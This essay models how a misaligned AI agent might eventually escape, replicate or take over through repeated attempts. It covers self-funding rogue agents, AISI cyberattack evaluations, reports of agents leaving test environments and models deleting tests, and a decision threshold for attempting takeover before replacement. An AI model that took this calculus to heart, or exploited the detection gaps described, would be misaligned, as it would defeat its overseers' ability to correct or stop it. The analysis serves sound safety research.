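- Somebody makes many attempts. A rogue agent might pay for them itself, or users might make them unknowingly by giving a misaligned model millions of ordinary jobs.
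- The attempts differ in ways that affect the result. If the same gap in the agent's abilities ruins every attempt, a thousand attempts are worth little more than one.
- Failures cost little. After a failure, the agent must be able to start again with about the same chance as before.
- A success lasts. Suppose one rogue copy gets started each month. If people remove each copy within two days, one is running about 7 percent of the time. If each copy runs for a year, about 12 are running at any time.

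### An agent that runs a business

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the cost of an agent's work with the cost of a human's. It assumed a constant hazard rate. After Ord pointed out Hamilton's analysis, Stakenborg published an updated version, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, which uses a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7. Stakenborg's work is the most explicit effort to put numbers on the argument from many attempts.

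In the updated model, an agent supports itself by selling its work, and a second agent checks the work before delivery. With a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the first agent succeeds at half of its week-long jobs. The second catches 45 percent of the failures, so 64 percent of the jobs they deliver are good. A delivered job costs them about $1,000 and sells for up to $6,000, the price of a human's work. Stakenborg estimates the pair would earn $2 million to $3 million a year.

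Before it can earn anything, the pair has to build a web presence, arrange a way to receive payments and find clients. Stakenborg treats this as a single plan that would take a person 160 hours. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

S(160) = 2^(−(160/40)^0.7) = 2^(−2.64) = 16 percent

and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.161)^10 = 83 percent

Both figures are correct, although Stakenborg elsewhere gives the failure rate for one attempt as 87.5 percent, when it should be 84. The figures also depend on which curve is assumed. A constant hazard rate would give a 6 percent chance of success in one attempt and a 48 percent chance of at least one success in ten, while METR's curve with β at 0.8 would give 25 and 94 percent.

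The figure for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. The next table drops this assumption, using the beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between plans:

| Correlation between attempts | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.67 (GPT-5 near its horizon) | 30% |
| 1 | 16% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for setting up a business. An agent that fails because every payment company requires proof of identity will fail again, but if it fails because nobody answered its first advertisement, a different advertisement might work.

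The attempts also cost money that the pair doesn't have yet. At Stakenborg's starting price of 22 cents per step and 80 steps per hour of human work, one attempt costs about $2,800. It costs $6,400 at 50 cents per step, which Stakenborg expects for agents with a 40-hour horizon. Ten attempts would cost $28,000 to $64,000, which is a large sum for an agent that has to borrow or steal it, though not for a company.

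### Nuisance or threat?

Stakenborg concludes that a self-supporting pair would be "an economic nuisance, not an existential threat", unless κ falls. It would fail at five out of every six plans that take a month, so it couldn't reliably grow or pursue complex goals. It could afford to use better models as companies release them, but not to train its own.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the estimate for setting up the business. If the pair has an 83 percent chance of getting started within ten attempts, it has the same chance of succeeding within ten attempts at any later plan of the same length and difficulty, and by then it has the money to pay for them. Even a three-month plan, which has a 2 percent chance under the model, would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 62 percent of the time. The nuisance conclusion holds only if retrying stops helping for some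 reason. One possible reason is that people resist harmful plans more than they resist a new business. A failed theft may bring in the police, which is a bigger setback than losing some money on a failed business.

Stakenborg also argues that several pairs couldn't overcome the limit by dividing a plan between them. If ten agents each take a 16-hour part, each has a 69 percent chance of success, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6 percent. One agent doing the whole plan has a 16 percent chance, which is higher because the model assumes that risk is greatest at the start of a task, and one agent starts only once. Zhao's analysis undermines this assumption, since a κ below 1 can come from differences between tasks even if the risk stays constant within each one. In that case, dividing the plan would not change its chance of success.

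Agents do much better if they can repeat a failed part without losing the others. Stakenborg calculates that the ten parts would then take about 230 hours of work in total and almost certainly succeed. Repeating the whole plan until it works would take up to about 1,000 hours on average. Stakenborg's calculation is for agents that trade services with one another and have no common plan, but the arithmetic is the same for one agent that saves its progress. This only works if the agent notices which part failed and the failure hasn't spoiled the rest.

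### The forecast and the measurements

Stakenborg started from a 50 percent horizon of five hours in February 2026. This matches the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the longest METR had measured when Cotra made forecasts for the year in January. Assuming the horizon would double every seven months, Stakenborg expected it to reach ten hours in September 2026 and 40 hours in November 2027.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in the month Stakenborg published the forecast. By November, recent models had reached about a work week, according to Faisal's account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues. That is around four times the September forecast, and about a year early. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 160 hours around mid-2027, rather than in January 2029 as Stakenborg projected. At that point, a single attempt at setting up the business would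 succeed half the time.

Under the model, today's best agents already have a 16 percent chance of success per attempt. The estimate's weak point is that it uses a horizon measured mainly on software. Results are harder to check in finding clients than in programming, and agents do worse on work that is harder to check. If the horizon for running a business were four hours, a tenth of the measured one, about one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to only 0.1 percent, and a 50 percent chance would take more than 6,000 attempts.

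### Occasional success in simulated attacks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in three of ten attempts. These were the first successes by any model.

An average score would have hidden much of this change. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, moderately more than the 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average, so most of the difference came from the three attempts that finished. AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress, so its success rate would probably have been higher with a larger budget.

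| Model | Simulation | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
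| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives three of ten. Either way, ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

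Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version solved both simulations.

Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones because it has stronger security controls and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way. Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate above about 78 percent on this simulation, but it covers only one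 network.

The results on The Last Ones fit the idea that agents succeed at long tasks occasionally before they succeed reliably. AISI saw no such stage on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the next model in the table always did. Developers who count on occasional successes as an early warning may therefore get no warning.

Attempts were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, and someone who ran them in parallel could finish most of them within a day.

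An agent could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer watching. AISI found that one of these, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as the most capable models released four months earlier. Those included Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones, so open-weight models may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. But four months is short compared with the time companies need to rebuild their defences.

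### Predicting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A developer might test a model on a thousand questions and then let it answer billions. If the model misbehaves once in a million answers, the test will almost certainly miss the problem, yet the model will misbehave about a thousand times in every billion answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting such behaviour from a small test.

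For each test question, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They can collect many answers to the same question, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a question that produces a harmful answer 1 percent of the time is much more worrying than one that does so once in a million times.

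They then look at the questions with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. When n is large, Q(n) often follows the pattern

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−a)

where c and a are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest-scoring questions in the test and use the formula to calculate Q(n) for much larger n. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

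Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01 percent, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 percent. Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 then halves −ln Q(n), from 9.2 to 4.6. If every further tenfold increase in n halves it again, one question in 10,000 is above 10 percent, and one in 100,000 is above 32 percent. A test that collects one answer to each of 1,000 questions would probably not produce the behaviour. But the worst of 100,000 questions would produce it about one time in three.

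If the model answers each of n questions once, and p₁ to pₙ are their elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that each attempt has its own chance of success. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one question producing the behaviour can be high even when no single question is likely to.

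They first tested the method on questions designed to get information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, predictions were that close 72 percent of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the questions underestimated it in 72 percent.

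Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it questions with two options. One option was misaligned, for example gaining power, avoiding being switched off, or copying itself elsewhere. Their predictions of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50 percent. Forecasts are most useful for these questions, because the problem has not yet appeared in testing.

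A model may act differently in a long task than it does when answering a multiple-choice question. The method also assumes that people ask the model questions similar to those in the test, which isn't true if they adapt their questions to the model. Jones and colleagues checked predictions for at most a thousand times as many questions as in the test, far fewer than the billions that models answer.

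The method would be hard to apply to complete plans. Estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance of success takes thousands of attempts, and each attempt at a week-long plan can cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers can't calculate the chance from the model's word probabilities either, because many different sequences of actions can lead to success. If every attempt fails, they have nothing to extrapolate from. The method is better suited to estimating how often an agent starts a misaligned plan than how often it finishes one.

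### Objections from the test conditions

AISI says that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. Sceptics have also accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiles the public evidence, mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores about as well as Mythos Preview in several tests of hacking skill, though this doesn't make Mythos Preview any less capable.

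The objection about weak defences applies less to Zero Energy, which follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. Still, strong controls are not the same as having people who notice an intruder and respond. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, which is another reason to be cautious about the perfect scores.

But an agent that can choose its target may not need to beat good defenders. If it only needs computing power, it can look for poorly defended networks. The objection is stronger for plans that require one particular target, such as the servers that hold a developer's models, where defenders know what they have to protect.

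### Ability is not motive

AISI told its agents to attack, so its success rates don't include the chance that a misaligned agent would decide to attack on its own. Suppose one run in 10,000 begins a harmful plan and one such plan in a hundred succeeds. Then only one run in a million ends in success, but across a million independent runs the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. About 99 plans would fail for every one that succeeded, and each failure would give people a chance to notice.

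Some evidence shows agents exceeding their instructions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the test in which agents took sustained action against real people. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that left its test environment in July and broke into another organisation's network. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

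Both incidents happened during evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and AISI's agents already had a hacking task. The incidents show that agents can overstep a task's limits, but not that they would start an attack during ordinary work such as bookkeeping. Still, an agent that oversteps while pursuing an assigned goal can do harm even if it has no hidden long-term goal.

### One stage is not the whole plan

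Breaking into a network is only one stage of rogue replication. The agent still has to install a copy of itself, pay for or steal enough computing power, keep the copy running and avoid discovery. If it always breaks in but succeeds at each of these four stages 30 percent of the time, it completes the whole plan 0.8 percent of the time. It would need about 85 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

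If the agent could repeat each of the four stages separately until it succeeded, it would need an average of only about 13 tries in total. Installing software and looking for another source of computing power are easy to repeat. Avoiding discovery is harder to retry, because people who find one copy can search for others and block the method the agent used.

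## What if failed attempts are noticed?

A misaligned agent has to be reliable if a failed attempt always gets it stopped, because it has only one chance, but if failures have no consequences, it can keep trying until it succeeds. The argument from many necessary parts and the argument from many attempts therefore differ mainly over what happens after a failure.

### A model of repeated attempts

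Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability q, it fails and people stop the agent for good. Otherwise it fails without consequences, and the agent tries again. The agent's chance of ever succeeding, W, is the chance that it succeeds now plus the chance that it gets to start over and succeeds later:

W = p + (1 − p − q) × W

Solving for W gives

W = p / (p + q)

If p is 1 percent, the agent has a 2 percent chance of ever succeeding when q is 50 percent, and a 50 percent chance when q is 1 percent. The odds of eventual success are p to q, so doubling p or halving q doubles the odds.

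| Success per attempt (p) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 17% |

W equals p if every failure gets the agent stopped (q = 1 − p), and it is 100 percent if no failure does (q = 0), however small p is. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably succeed eventually if fewer than one attempt in a thousand gets it stopped.

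The formula allows unlimited attempts, but the agent doesn't need very many. If p and q are both 1 percent, its chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts is 43 percent.

To stop an agent after a failed attempt, people have to notice the failure, trace it to the agent, and shut down every copy of the agent. If they notice 80 percent of failures, trace half of those, and stop the agent in half of the cases they trace, q is only about 20 percent. An agent with a p of 1 percent then has a 5 percent chance of eventually succeeding.

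### Simultaneous attempts, similar failures and learning

Detection protects people only if they can respond before the next attempt. If a hundred attempts start at the same moment, noticing every failure does not lower the chance that one of them succeeds. A slow response also leaves time for more attempts. Suppose an agent starts one attempt a day and q is 50 percent, but people need ten days to shut it down after they first notice a failure. The extra attempts raise its chance of success from 2 percent to 11 percent.

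The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of this problem with several agents in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. One agent escapes from a laboratory and spreads across servers in one country, and later an unrelated agent does the same in another. If six months pass between the escapes, people may have dealt with the first agent before the second starts to spread, but if only a few days pass, they have to deal with both at once. The agents needn't communicate for this to happen. A war or a natural disaster could improve many agents' chances of success at the same time, and one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in.

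Retrying helps an agent less when its attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If one plan in ten works 10 percent of the time and the others never work, an agent that keeps repeating its first plan has an average chance of 1 percent per attempt. When q, the chance that a failed attempt is detected, is 1 percent, the agent eventually succeeds 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if every plan had a 1 percent chance. When q is 50 percent, the figures are 1.7 and 2 percent, which are closer because the agent seldom gets many attempts. Shared failures among copies of a model therefore protect people most when detection is poor.

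Shared blind spots among the defenders have the opposite effect. A good average detection rate is weak evidence of safety if the misses are all of one kind. Suppose defenders always notice and stop failed attempts at half of all plans, and never notice failed attempts at the other half. The average q is about 50 percent, which suggests that an agent with a p of 1 percent has a 2 percent chance of success. But half the time the agent has a plan it can repeat indefinitely, so its real chance is about 50 percent.

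Defenders can also learn from a failure that doesn't let them stop the agent. Suppose they notice every failure, and each one lets them halve the agent's chance of success in later attempts. An agent with a 1 percent chance on its first attempt then has at most a 2 percent chance of ever succeeding (1 percent plus 0.5 percent plus 0.25 percent, and so on). If they notice only one failure in ten, that chance is about 18 percent.

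The agent may also learn from its failures. Suppose its chance of success on each attempt starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure. If q is 1 percent, this learning raises its chance of eventual success from 50 to 89 percent. If q is 50 percent, that chance rises only from 2 to 4 percent, because people usually stop the agent before it has learned much.

### Three kinds of harm

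Some harmful acts are irreversible and need to succeed only once. If an agent leaks the files that make up a developer's most capable model, for example, nobody can recall all the copies. Because one success is enough, the agent's chance of causing the harm is p/(p + q). To prevent the leak, people have to notice an earlier failed attempt or catch the agent partway through. They have many more opportunities to do so if the act takes a month to prepare than if it takes ten minutes.

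An agent running a hidden operation for months has to get started and then escape notice every week. If its chance of exposure is 5 percent each week, its chance of staying hidden for 26 weeks is 0.95^26, or 26 percent. If failed starts have no consequences but exposure ends the whole operation, the agent can keep trying to start until one attempt works. Its chance of eventual success is then also 26 percent, whether each start works 30 percent of the time or 3 percent. Getting better at starting would save the agent time but wouldn't make it more likely to stay hidden.

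Extra copies can even lower a hidden agent's chance of lasting. If finding one copy leads people to all the others, two copies must both stay hidden, and its chance falls to 7 percent. If people find each copy separately, the chance that at least one lasts rises to 46 percent. The danger from a hidden agent therefore depends greatly on whether people who find one copy look for the others.

An agent might do gradual damage that people can repair, such as stealing small sums or introducing faults into software. Its first success hardly matters, because the amount of damage at any time is the rate of successes multiplied by how long the damage from each one lasts. If an agent introduces ten faults a week and people take four weeks to find and fix each one, about 40 faults are present at any time. If they take one week, there are about ten. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and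 probability q of leading people to stop the agent, the expected number of successes before they stop it is p/q. This is one when both are 1 percent and 100 when q is a hundredth of p.

People can't repair damage if it also disables the tools they need to repair it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about artificial superintelligence (ASI) for about two decades, gives an example from spaceflight. NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA permanently lost contact. Similarly, an agent that corrupts a company's backups or monitoring damages what the company would use to find and repair the problem, unlike an agent that corrupts a spreadsheet.

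A reader of *Irretrievability* restates the problem in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. Control fails when a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. This describes gradual damage well, since small harms can add up to a large one if they arrive faster than people repair them.

### Acting now or waiting

So far p and q have been fixed, as if the agent kept trying whatever its chances. An agent that cares about outcomes might compare the value of an attempt with the value of holding back. Let S be how much it values success, F how much it values a failed attempt, and N how much it values not acting now. It should act if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than N, or in other words if p is above the threshold

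p* = (N − F) / (S − F)

In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith considers an employee who is thinking of stealing $10 million from her company. She has about even odds of success, but if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Carlsmith distinguishes how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her job. To illustrate with invented values, suppose keeping her job is worth 40 to her, a successful theft is worth 60 after subtracting the exile and the guilt, and prison is worth −100. She should then steal only if her chance of success is above 140/160, or 88 percent, so at even odds she should stay honest. If the company is about to dismiss her and not acting is worth 0, the threshold falls to 63 percent. If she expects to go to prison anyway, it is zero.

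For an AI agent, replacement or retraining plays the part of dismissal. Suppose that it cares only about a successful takeover, so that S is 1 and F is 0, and that it expects a better chance, P, later on. It will be able to use that chance only if its goals survive until then, which has probability s. Waiting is then worth s × P, and

p* = s × P

The next table assumes P is 60 percent. The last column gives the average number of failures before the first success if such agents each made one attempt in turn, exactly at their threshold.

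| Chance that the agent's goals survive | Success chance above which it acts now | Failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 12% | 7.3 |
| 5% | 3% | 32 |

An agent that expects developers to replace it soon should attempt takeover even though the attempt will probably fail. Agents that can wait are more worrying in this respect, because their first attempt may well succeed.

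The same reasoning applies month by month. If an agent's chance of success doubles every 3.6 months, about as fast as time horizons have recently grown, waiting another month is worthwhile only if the risk of replacement in that month is below about 17 percent. The chance can't keep doubling, though. An agent that already has a 90 percent chance can gain at most 10 percentage points, so it should not wait if its goals have more than a 10 percent chance of being lost in the meantime.

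In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considers whether a model would behave well in training in order to gain power later. One example imagines three future models, GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, of which only GPT-8 could escape. Even if GPT-6 keeps its goals through its own training, it has a reason to wait only if GPT-8 will want similar things. That could happen either because GPT-6 can influence how its successors are trained or because similar training tends to produce similar goals. If each new generation had a 30 percent chance of keeping the goal, s would be 9 percent after two generations. With a P of 80 percent, GPT-6's threshold would be 7 percent.

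Good behaviour in training might not protect an agent's goals either. Carlsmith compares the agent to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While they work, a machine adjusts their brain to make them better at stacking. They might well end up caring about bricks instead of charity. If an agent expects similar changes to its own goals, its s is low even if it cooperates fully.

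But an agent that gains little by waiting won't necessarily attempt a takeover. It might instead pursue what it wants openly during training and let the training change it. This option is less attractive the more ambitious the agent is. Carlsmith imagines an agent that could make a dozen paperclips now or 10^70 after a takeover. If it values each paperclip equally, even a tiny chance of a successful takeover is worth more to it than the dozen. An agent that mainly wants at least one paperclip gains almost nothing from a takeover, so it would need a nearly 100 percent chance of success to attempt one.

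In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover depends heavily on assuming that takeover would be easy. If success is nearly certain, the agent can ignore how bad failure would be, and a slight preference for having power is enough to motivate an attempt. Otherwise, it matters how bad failure would be for the agent and how good its alternatives are. One commenter on the essay adds that people also live among others who don't fully share their values, yet violent takeovers are much rarer than one would expect if differing values were enough to cause them. The threshold formula suggests that this is because most people have a tolerable life to lose, which makes N much larger than F, though the same may not be true of an agent facing deletion.

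All this assumes the agent plans coherently and estimates its chances of success fairly well. A confused agent could act far too early, which would give people more warning, or act when it has no reason to, which would make its behaviour harder to predict.

### Will failed attempts give warning?

Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that humanity won't get a second chance at alignment, because "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people will have neither.

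Carlsmith defines a first critical try more precisely as the first moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, could disempower humanity if it chose to. From then on, safety depends on what the AIs want, because nothing else would stop them. People may not know when that moment has arrived. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to prevent any single AI from ever reaching this position, for example by keeping power widely distributed. Preventing a group from reaching it would be harder, since people will probably need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check.

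The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what comes before it. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from experiments and from failures that kill nobody, including by studying small models that misbehave or pretend to be aligned. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, because training rewards impressive work and selects against models that hold back. He expects weaker AIs to do things almost as impressive before any AI can overpower everyone. Sam Marks, in a comment quoted by a reader of *Irretrievability*, adds that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

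Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* that safe tests differ from the dangerous case because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a dishonest person can tell that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. A weak AI that reasons correctly will likewise see that it can't win. So an agent's good behaviour while p is below p* doesn't show what it will do when p is above p*.

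The reply is strongest against tests that the agent recognises as hopeless opportunities, and weaker against failed attempts. An agent that expects to be replaced may have a threshold of 3 percent, and an agent that misjudges its chances may act below its threshold. If either tried and failed, people would have direct evidence of what it wants while they could still stop it. Whether this happens depends on facts about the agent that neither side can derive from the general argument.

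Yudkowsky says he never claimed that we learn nothing from earlier AIs. NASA lost the space probe Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, despite ground tests, earlier missions and well-understood physics. Several readers conclude that the real dispute is about whether people will learn enough. One of them objects that analogies with probes and wars can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much of what researchers learn from weak AIs carries over to strong ones. Carlsmith offers the moon landing as an opposing example, since people got it right the first time by practising under similar enough conditions.

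Small steps between models might help. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that methods only have to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on, rather than directly from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. A commenter replies that this relies on each new model doing nothing drastic before people have updated their defences. Smaller steps reduce the risk at each step, but they help much less if developers move to the next model before anyone has understood the current one.

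Passing the first critical try also doesn't end the danger, because later models bring further tries, and what people learn from each model has to reduce the risk quickly enough. One reader of *Irretrievability* notes that if the risk at the nth try shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, a disaster is eventually certain. Starting from a 10 percent risk, the total risk of disaster would be 26 percent after ten tries and would keep rising towards 100. If the risk shrank in proportion to 1/n², the total would never exceed 16 percent.

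Another reader asks whether the AI also faces a first critical try. It has never taken over a world before, and its plan could fail for the same reasons as a probe or a startup. This is a fair point, and it favours people when q is high. But a successful takeover may be permanent, whereas another commenter is very sceptical that a failed one would lead to lasting protection against the next. If people defeat one agent and then train a similar successor, they have stopped that copy, but q is still low for that kind of agent.

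A lack of failed attempts is also weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would usually wait. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned. If a misaligned model had a 90 percent chance of making a noticeable attempt by now, seeing none lowers your estimate to about 1 percent. If that chance was only 20 percent, your estimate falls only to about 8 percent. Retraining every model that acts early can weaken the evidence further, because the misaligned models that remain will increasingly be those that wait.

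### Do people respond to the failures they notice?

Organisations have responded to recent incidents, at least when the failure happened in their own tests. AISI tightened its testing after the hacking exercise in which agents acted against real people, and Anthropic published its own assessment. Publishing helps other organisations learn from the failure too.

But nine runs of that exercise went wrong. There might have been only one if someone had noticed the first and stopped the exercise at once, but the runs may have overlapped, or nobody may have noticed in time. Either way, the response did more to protect later tests than to protect the people affected by this exercise.

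AISI was also unusually well placed to act, because it was looking for dangerous behaviour and could pause its own tests without cutting off paying customers. A company whose agents do millions of ordinary jobs has more trouble picking out one bad run and loses money if it withdraws a model. If METR's reviewers are right to suspect weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, q may be lower than outsiders would assume, even at a developer that publicly examines its own incidents.

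Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures that annoy users. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* say that models now less often delete the tests their code is supposed to pass, and that OpenAI has reduced the lying seen in o3. One of them also finds newer models less flattering but colder. These are impressions, but they fit the idea that developers work on the faults people see. They don't show that a model has lost the tendency to cheat, because it might only have stopped cheating where people look.

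Christiano is pessimistic about the wider response, despite expecting to learn a lot from failures. Developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it first. There may never be an event that convinces everyone of the danger, and even if everyone agreed, the world might respond unproductively. In 2019 Christiano thought it about as likely as not that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic lowered that estimate.

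Older disasters show that people can know about a weakness and leave it in place. Before the Second World War, the French high command disregarded war games suggesting that Germany might attack through the Ardennes forest. A reader of *Irretrievability* recalls that at least two people had calculated, in classified Soviet reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities considered the technical fix too expensive for such a risk and relied instead on a rule in the operating manual, although the control room didn't display the value operators needed to follow it.
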